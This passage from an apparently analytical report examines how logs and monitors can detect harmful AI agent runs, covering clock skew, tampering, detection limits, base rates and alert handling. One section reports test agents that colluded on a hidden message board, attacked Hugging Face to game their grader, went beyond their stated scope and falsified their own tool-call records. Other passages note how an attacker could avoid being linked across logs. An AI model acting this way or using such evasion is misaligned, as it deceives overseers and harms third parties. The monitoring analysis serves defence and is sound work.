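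- How far apart can the clocks be, and how precise are the timestamps?
- Can records arrive late, arrive in the wrong order or get lost?
- Does a name such as `c.csv` or an account refer to the same thing in every log?
- What could an attacker have changed in the records?

None of the published systems sampled gives a number for how far apart its clocks may be, although a 2007 study found only about 74% of some 8,000 web servers within 10 seconds of the correct time. A 10-second error hardly matters for a leak that takes six hours, but it matters a lot for agents that make several calls a second.

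Splitting logs into time windows can lose the order of an attack's steps even when the machines' clocks agree. CrossGuard, a learned detector for industrial systems, analyses 15-minute windows. In its own test installation, the attack steps were 45 to 75 minutes apart, so no window could contain two consecutive steps. CrossGuard leaves joining evidence across windows to the company's central alert system and doesn't specify how.

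On delivery, 52 of the audited papers describe detectors that read event records from computers. Four of the 52 mention a condition or convention for the order in which records arrive, and none specifies when its conclusions still hold if records are late or lost. Missing records are easy to misread. If $K$ is everything in the logs and $q$ is "somebody logged on to B", then

$$K \not\models q \quad \text{is not the same as} \quad K \models \neg q.$$

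An analyst who infers from a missing record that no logon happened needs a reason to believe that the log is complete for that machine and period. A late record can add a link between two agents but can't undo one that correct records have established. A finding that nobody approved the recipient is less secure because a late record could overturn it, as in the earlier case where the approval reached RTEC late.

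Tampering gets the least attention. In 28 of 38 audited detector papers, the researchers either trust the audit system and its stored records or put tampering out of scope. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish between attackers who can change only a file's date, those who can delete or delay single records, those who control one machine, and those who control every sensor. If an attacker controls every sensor, records alone can't show whether an unrecorded event took place. The forged histories that defeated the first payee rules are a different problem, because the log accurately recorded text that an outsider had made up.

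### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability, and each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board inside an internal service for software packages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

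Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

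The agents divided the work, with one handing out hundreds of assignments that others passed on. Of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, 9 contained work that came from this agent directly or indirectly. On the evening of 11 July, a separate run read four files from a public Hugging Face dataset, which by itself is an ordinary download. The files contained output from Hugging Face's production servers. Other agents had broken into those servers and uploaded the data to the dataset.

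Still, some of the logs did not look harmless. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and took part anyway. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning together with the actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible but retrospective, and METR's investigation didn't cover safeguards. For most of the 700 agents, then, joining the logs was probably needed less to detect that something was wrong than to discover how large the attack was and whose servers it had reached.

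### What could have connected the runs

The board's location was the most useful shared identifier. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion such as mentions of Hugging Face's address. A later search for the board's name followed by the two letters that began agents' messages returned 1,196. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, so each search missed some that the other found.

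Credentials also linked the runs. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. A monitor could flag any outside credential that appears in two supposedly isolated runs when neither task supplied it. This rule works without knowledge of the plan and should produce few false alarms, although two agents can find the same exposed credential independently. The agents also stored stolen data and tools in one outside account from 9 to 13 July, and the account's name would have connected the runs that used it.

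Logins were less help because many of the test workloads used the same one for the package service, so a login alone couldn't distinguish one agent from another. On the board, agents chose their own names. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a project phase and learned only on its third visit that the name belonged to an agent.

Group-level patterns count agents and ignore what each one intends. For a folder $n$, a monitor could compute

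$$N(n,t) = \big|\{a : a \text{ wrote to } n \text{ during the hour before } t\}\big|$$

and raise an alert when $N$ exceeds, say, 20. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over 1,000 messages. The difficulty is that agents installing software through a shared service also create entries in common folders, so the threshold would have to come from ordinary use. A better version would count only entries that match no real package.

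Another sign is that many agents suddenly converge on one target. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, although they had many different tasks. But agents can also converge for innocent reasons. For example, if a popular software package breaks, hundreds of agents may visit the same help page within an hour.

### What did reveal the incident

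OpenAI had found an earlier version of the board two weeks before the breach. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing the internal network. The responders traced this to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to an administrator-level compromise of the package service. OpenAI writes that the significance of the messages was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Joining the logs better would not have helped with the June alert, because the staff had already seen that the agents were exchanging messages.

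According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, the target of the attack, uses a language model to sort its security alerts and detected the break-in by correlating several signals. Its analysis agents then reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs who was behind the attack, and when it published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model the attacker had used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

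On 19 July, unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. The calls were not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating them OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the outside storage account. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the name of the same storage account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

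Three exact matches (credentials, a hostname and an account) joined the two investigations. Finding them depended on both companies having kept the records and on someone asking for them, but did not require a theory of attack stages.

### Gaps in the joined record

METR faced the six questions in practice. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the timestamps. It checked its method against 20 calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

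Some agents had also altered their own records. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or use "affected" differently.

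The analysis was another source of error. METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a deceptive change to a private Hugging Face code repository without making clear that it was malicious. A language model that reads many joined logs may therefore connect the right events but misjudge them.

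### The price of a long memory

A company has to keep records for three months to connect an export in January with a message in March. Storing them costs less than having a language model read them. At 18,000 traces a day and an assumed 100 events per trace, 90 days of records contain 162 million events, or about 162 gigabytes at a kilobyte each. Reading them once, at 200 tokens per event, would take 32 billion tokens. METR spent about $400,000 in API credits over six days on a much narrower question.

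False links also grow faster than the log. Suppose 20 runs a day send something to the same large client. They form 190 pairs in one day, but over 90 days the 1,800 runs form about 1.6 million pairs, almost all harmless. Rare values make better links than common ones, so a program could ignore any recipient or file that appears in hundreds of runs, but an attacker could then use a popular folder to avoid being linked.

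The longer a company keeps full arguments and results, the more customer data, private messages and working passwords its log contains, and the more attractive the log is to steal. One compromise is to keep an index of which runs touched each file, credential and recipient, and when, but store only a hash of each value. The company has to hash each value separately, rather than all together as in Sharif's proposed log format. Hashes protect long random credentials well, but anyone who can compute them can test a list of likely e-mail addresses against the index. The index also can't link a file's uses before and after it is renamed unless the log recorded the renaming.

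Access can be as hard to get as storage. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, could not query the main model involved, and had to accept redactions of some details OpenAI considered proprietary. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in it. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the log's stolen credentials inside the company.

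### When the pieces belong to different companies

No single company had the whole Hugging Face attack in its ordinary records. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face had records of the effects on its servers. The storage provider had records of uploads from the account of a user whose credentials had leaked, and a cloud company's customer had a program that the agents used as a relay. The storage provider and the cloud company's customer could each easily have mistaken their part of the attack for the misuse of one account.

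Once companies suspect something, they can compare identifiers without exchanging full logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have matched hashes of the credentials, but only because the agents had reused the same credentials and storage account for days. A careful attacker would use a separate account with each provider and pass the results along by hand, which leaves no common value to search for.

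How much it matters that evidence is split across providers depends on where the harm takes place. When agents from three providers take data from one company, that company's own systems handle every export and every link, so it can join the evidence without the providers' help. If a user instead asks three providers for parts of a dangerous procedure and combines the answers at home, the only complete record is on the user's computer. Each provider has only a third of the plan, and keeping its logs longer would not give it the rest.

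## How far a log can separate harm from ordinary work

Joining logs gives a monitor more information, but even a complete record may be consistent with both a leak and legitimate work. There is a mathematical limit on how well any monitor can tell the two apart. The limit depends only on the information the monitor receives, not on whether it uses patterns, temporal rules or a language model.

### A limit on every monitor

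Let $H(x)$ be the probability that a harmful run produces the trace $x$, and $B(x)$ the probability that a benign run does. For a set of traces $A$, write $H(A)$ and $B(A)$ for the chances that a run's trace falls in that set. The total variation distance is the largest possible difference between these chances:

$$\mathrm{TV}(H,B) = \max_A\,\big[H(A)-B(A)\big] = \tfrac12\sum_x |H(x)-B(x)|.$$

It is 0 if harmful and benign runs produce every trace equally often, and 1 if no trace can come from both.

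Every monitor flags some set of traces $A$. Its detection rate $D$ is then $H(A)$ and its false-positive rate $F$ is $B(A)$, so

$$D - F = H(A) - B(A) \leq \mathrm{TV}(H,B).$$

A monitor with random verdicts is equivalent to one that picks at random which set of traces to flag. Its $D-F$ is the average of the differences for those sets, so it can't exceed the largest one. The best monitor flags exactly those traces that a harmful run is more likely to produce than a benign run, which makes $D-F$ equal to the distance. If the distance is 0.3, a monitor that flags 10% of benign runs can catch at most 40% of harmful ones.

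Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) state the bound in this form in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, and note that it covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. If a monitor can look up a staff directory, the directory counts as part of $x$. Changing the monitor's threshold trades one kind of error for the other but can't remove the overlap between the two sources, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains for detectors of AI-written text.

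### The twins with and without the approval

For the invented log and its benign twin, the distance is 0 if the monitor can't read approvals and 1 if it can. Over many runs, approvals separate the two less reliably, because employees forget to record them and a corrupt employee may approve an accomplice. Suppose, as in the plan-recognition example, that the company has a recorded approval for 95% of auditor hand-overs and 1% of leaks, and that the runs otherwise look the same.

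| What the monitor sees | Share of leaks | Share of hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals hidden: the four calls | 100% | 100% |
| Approvals visible: the four calls with an approval | 1% | 95% |
| Approvals visible: the four calls without one | 99% | 5% |

With approvals hidden, the distance is 0, and a monitor that catches 30% of leaks must also flag at least 30% of hand-overs. A more capable model would not change this. With approvals visible, the distance is

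$$\tfrac12\big(|0.01-0.95| + |0.99-0.05|\big) = 0.94,$$

and the best monitor simply flags runs without an approval, which catches 99% of leaks and 5% of hand-overs.

### NEXUS on matched tasks

Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS, the monitor that checks an agent's plan before it runs, in conditions similar to the case with approvals hidden. They used 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark whose benign tasks are harmful ones rewritten to keep the topic but remove the harm. NEXUS received the functions each task called for, sorted into types by keyword, but not the task's prompt.

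Its precision was 0.508 and its recall, which is the detection rate, was 0.705. These figures imply roughly the following counts.

| | Harmful tasks | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 124 | 120 |
| Passed | 52 | 56 |

The detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. The F1 score of 0.591 is lower than the 0.667 a monitor would have scored by flagging all 352 tasks.

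Hossain and colleagues conclude that when a harmful and a benign task share the same plan, the evidence of harm lies in the intent expressed in the prompt, which plan-level monitors "of any kind" cannot detect. Another of their tests, in which the plans did differ, supports this explanation. NEXUS stopped all 100 prompt injections and let through 99 of 100 matched controls, which lacked the unsafe step.

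"Of any kind" goes too far, though, because a log can hold much more than a list of functions, including the recipient, the text of a message and the results of earlier calls. The test shows that the list was nearly useless to NEXUS, but not how well a monitor would do with the full traces of the same tasks.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

A poor score may also mean that the monitor failed to use the evidence it had. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates the two explanations with a test where the total variation distance is known exactly. In the test, an assistant tells a user a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to that user or leaked from another customer's record.

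When both values came from the same pool and a coin toss decided which value belonged to whom, the distance was 0. All nine language models scored at chance, the best possible result at that distance. In another version, the leaked value was always of the wrong type, for example a blood group given as a delivery address. The distance was then 1. A 20-line program got every case right, but the language models averaged only 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

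In a follow-up test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average score from 58.9% to 83.8%. This instruction made no difference when the distance was 0. A low score alone doesn't prove that the log lacks the evidence, so a company whose monitor does badly should first try a more specific instruction or a simple rule. The measured detection rate minus the false positive rate gives only a minimum for the distance. For the five general obligations on AgentDojo, that minimum is about 0.41, ignoring sampling error.

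### When harmful runs are rare

Even a log that separates the two groups fairly well can produce mostly false alerts. If a share $\pi$ of all runs is harmful, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The five obligations had a detection rate of 70.1% and a false-positive rate of 29.3%. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a million runs include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 benign ones. The monitor would flag about 70 of the harmful runs and about 293,000 of the benign ones, so only about one alert in 4,200 would come from a harmful run.

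| Harmful runs | Real alerts at these rates | False-positive rate at which half the alerts are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 42 | 0.71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 420 | 0.070% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 0.0070% |

For half the alerts in the last row to be real, the monitor could flag only about one benign run in 14,000. Catching more harmful runs would help little, because even if the monitor caught all 100, still only about one alert in 2,900 would be real. A false-positive rate this low is also hard to verify. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester would need about 43,000 benign runs without a single flag to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.007%, and AgentDojo has only 123 usable benign runs by GPT-4o.

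A large total variation distance doesn't guarantee good detection at such a low false-positive rate. In the approval example the distance is 0.94, but a monitor that achieves it flags 5% of hand-overs. To flag only 0.007% of them, the best monitor would have to let through nearly all runs that lack an approval, and would catch only about 0.14% of leaks. A much smaller distance can be more useful if it comes from evidence that never occurs in ordinary work, such as a message to a known criminal's address. If a tenth of leaks contain such evidence, a monitor that flags only that evidence catches 10% of leaks with no false alerts.

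Published detectors show the same drop in precision. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them would produce about 12 false alerts for every real one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, one alert in 250 would be real. The paper's detectors also flagged hard benign cases more often than other benign ones, so their precision depends on the kind of ordinary work being logged as well as on how rare attacks are.

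Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector of failed runs had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on test data where 87% of runs had failed. They calculated that the precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and to 0.06 if 1% did.

### What Snowflake's reviewers found

Snowflake's figures for its own detector give an idea of these proportions in practice, although they all come from the company itself. Snowflake's reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions.

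| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

At most 8% of the flags were correct, even counting every unresolved case as real. Most of the authorised sessions involved tasks such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, whose steps resemble those of an attack. The detection model's confidence poorly predicted which flags were real. Snowflake warns against reading these figures as production accuracy, because the detector had selected the sessions. Nobody reviewed a matching sample of unflagged sessions, so the figures don't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

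A good detector can have a precision of 3.4%. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a detector would have to be about 350 times as likely to flag a harmful session as a benign one to reach that precision. The five obligations are only 2.4 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign session.

In another post, Snowflake describes a two-stage detector. A cheap model screens every trace and passes suspicious ones to a reasoning model, which also receives context such as the user's role and the authorised scope of the work. Because of this context, the detector cleared the company's own security testers, but the trial couldn't show whether it would still catch a tester who abused their authorisation.

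A separate trial on about 12,000 traces from engineering staff is more informative. The detector flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had shut down a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were software development that looked like someone mapping a network. Three other models read every trace, including the unflagged ones, and people reviewed the cases where those models disagreed. An incident that all the models misjudged would still have gone unnoticed.

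### Evidence that widens the gap

Extra evidence can't reduce the total variation distance, because the best monitor can always ignore the evidence. Extra evidence increases the distance only if it helps distinguish harmful runs from benign runs that used to look the same.

The task statement would separate the harmful task from the benign one in many of the AgentHarm pairs. It also lets a monitor spot overreach by comparing what the agent did with what the user asked for. It helps much less against a dishonest user, who can write "send the customer file to our auditor".

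Earlier steps in the session can matter just as much. When the NEXUS monitor checked each turn alone, it caught none of the 95 unsafe turns in a set of multi-turn tests. After Hossain and colleagues gave it a memory of sensitive data, permissions and blocked attempts from earlier turns, it caught all 95 and flagged none of 25 legitimate sessions. They wrote the sessions themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would do on real ones.

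Data provenance had a smaller effect in recorded runs. Information about whether the payee was familiar increased the gap between the detection and false positive rates of Kekatos and colleagues' payment rule from 35 to 46 percentage points, though with only 25 benign runs.

An approval or a provenance record widens the gap between harmful and benign traces only while an attacker can't forge it. $H$ depends on how attackers choose to make their runs look, and a forged approval moves a harmful trace closer to the benign ones. The best evidence therefore comes from systems that neither the agent nor an outsider can write to.

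The effects of a run can be more informative than the behaviour that caused them. Cao and colleagues studied programs that agents had written to work unattended, for instance to play the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo or to adjust the number of servers behind an online service. The researchers changed the environment, which made some programs fail while others kept working. They then compared several ways of detecting the failures.

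| What triggers the alarm | Failures missed (Seaquest / Kangaroo / servers) | Alarms on programs that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 52% / 55% / 64% | 23% / 8% / 13% |
| Departure from normal records | 5% / 18% / 0% | 69% / 58% / 52% |
| Successes fall below half the usual number | 7% / 9% / 8% | 11% / 0% / 0% |

Searching for unusual records caught most failures but also flagged many harmless changes. Counting successes caught nearly as many failures with far fewer false alarms. These were accidental failures rather than attacks, however, and for a leak there is often no count of successes that would reveal it, because an agent can complete its assigned task perfectly while leaking the data.

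Models also need a procedure for using the evidence. In Xu's test, models scored 68.2% when they received the true stored value but no instruction to compare it with the assistant's answer. All six models scored 100% when they also received a comparison rule. They scored at chance when they had to imagine what a second run would have produced.

### Early warning against certainty

A longer trace can only increase the distance, so waiting can make a monitor's verdict more certain. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of ordinary runs that reach each point in the log. In this example, one run in 10,000 is a leak, and every leak follows the four steps.

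| Flag the run when it contains | Time left before the 15:00 message | Ordinary runs flagged | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An export | 6 hours | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Also the compression | 5 h 40 min | 4% | 1 in 400 |
| Also the share link | 4 hours | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Also a request to send the link outside | none | 0.5% | 1 in 50 |
| All of these, and no recorded approval | none | 0.025% | 1 in 3.5 |

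The last row uses the same approval rates as before, so it misses 1% of leaks. Its evidence gives no advance warning, but a monitor that checks the message before the mail tool runs can still stop the leak. Later evidence, such as a customer's data turning up for sale, would be even stronger but would come too late to prevent the leak. It would still help the company find similar runs and label them for future tests.

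*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict an unethical action before it happens. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alerts are correct when 8% of cases are bad. No tested model met both conditions, even though 8% is a far higher share than most companies would expect.

How much harm waiting does depends on whether damage accumulates. In Cao and colleagues' replays of Seaquest, waiting one, two or three days after an alarm lost about 5%, 14% and 21% of ten days' normal performance. A leak, by contrast, may do nearly all its damage as soon as the message is sent, so a check just before sending is much more valuable than one an hour later.

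### Blocking, asking or reviewing

A company can respond to a weak signal without stopping the run. NEXUS can allow a plan, send it back for revision, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. These responses carry penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 respectively, with further penalties for letting an unsafe plan through or interrupting a safe one. Two critical rule violations always lead to a block, while a single one leads to a block or a request for confirmation, depending on a learned risk score.

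The best response to an alert depends on how likely the alert is to be real. Suppose a leak costs $50,000 and wrongly blocking a run costs $500. Asking for confirmation costs $1 and prevents half of leaks. Holding the run for a human reviewer costs $15 and prevents 90%. The table gives the average gain or loss per alert, compared with letting the run continue.

| Share of alerts that are real | Block | Ask for confirmation | Hold for review |
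|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,200 | −$488 | +$5 | −$4 |
| 3.4%, as in Snowflake's review | +$1,239 | +$860 | +$1,534 |
| 50% | +$24,750 | +$12,499 | +$22,485 |

The boundaries would move if the stakes were different. When the stakes are moderate, a weak signal justifies only a minor response, but a severe enough harm can justify blocking on a very weak signal.

Confirmation also gives the company the missing approval record, which later checks can use, if the right person answers. That person is often not the user. In a prompt injection, the user may notice a payment they never requested, but in a decomposition attack, the user is the attacker and will say yes. For the invented log, the owner of the customer records would be a better person to ask.

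People also stop reading confirmation requests when nearly all of them are for harmless actions. At Snowflake's volume of 18,000 traces a day, a false-positive rate of 29.3% would generate almost 5,300 requests a day. With the figures in the first row of the table, asking for confirmation is no longer worthwhile if it prevents fewer than about 8% of leaks.

NEXUS itself requested confirmation too often in a harder test of 200 plans. It interrupted 16 of the 35 harmless plans, mostly to request confirmation, and requested confirmation for 35 of the 71 plans it should have blocked. It never requested a revision, although 40 plans needed one. The paper gives two different totals for NEXUS's confirmation requests, 96 and 121, so these counts may contain errors. GPT-4o chose the right response more often than NEXUS, but in only 55.5% of cases. Both were better at judging whether a plan was suspicious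 than at choosing how to respond to it.

Reviewers' time limits how many alerts they can check. If each alert takes 15 minutes, 5,300 alerts a day would occupy about 165 full-time reviewers, while 36 a day, the number at Snowflake's reported flag rate, would occupy one or two. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Reviewers also need more options than "harmful" and "harmless". Snowflake's reviewers can ask for more context and must give a reason for every decision. They treat a flag as the start of an investigation rather than a finding about a person.

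An alarm that often goes off needlessly can still be useful if responding to it is inexpensive and safe. When Cao and colleagues let an alarm call an agent to repair its server-management program, the alarm based on unusual records also went off in 68% of the deployments where the program still worked. These needless repair sessions did no harm. Calling the agent was worthwhile as long as a session cost less than the value of about three days of the program's full performance. However, the program was failing in over half of all the deployments, and a company that expects one harmful run in 10,000 can spend far less on each alert.
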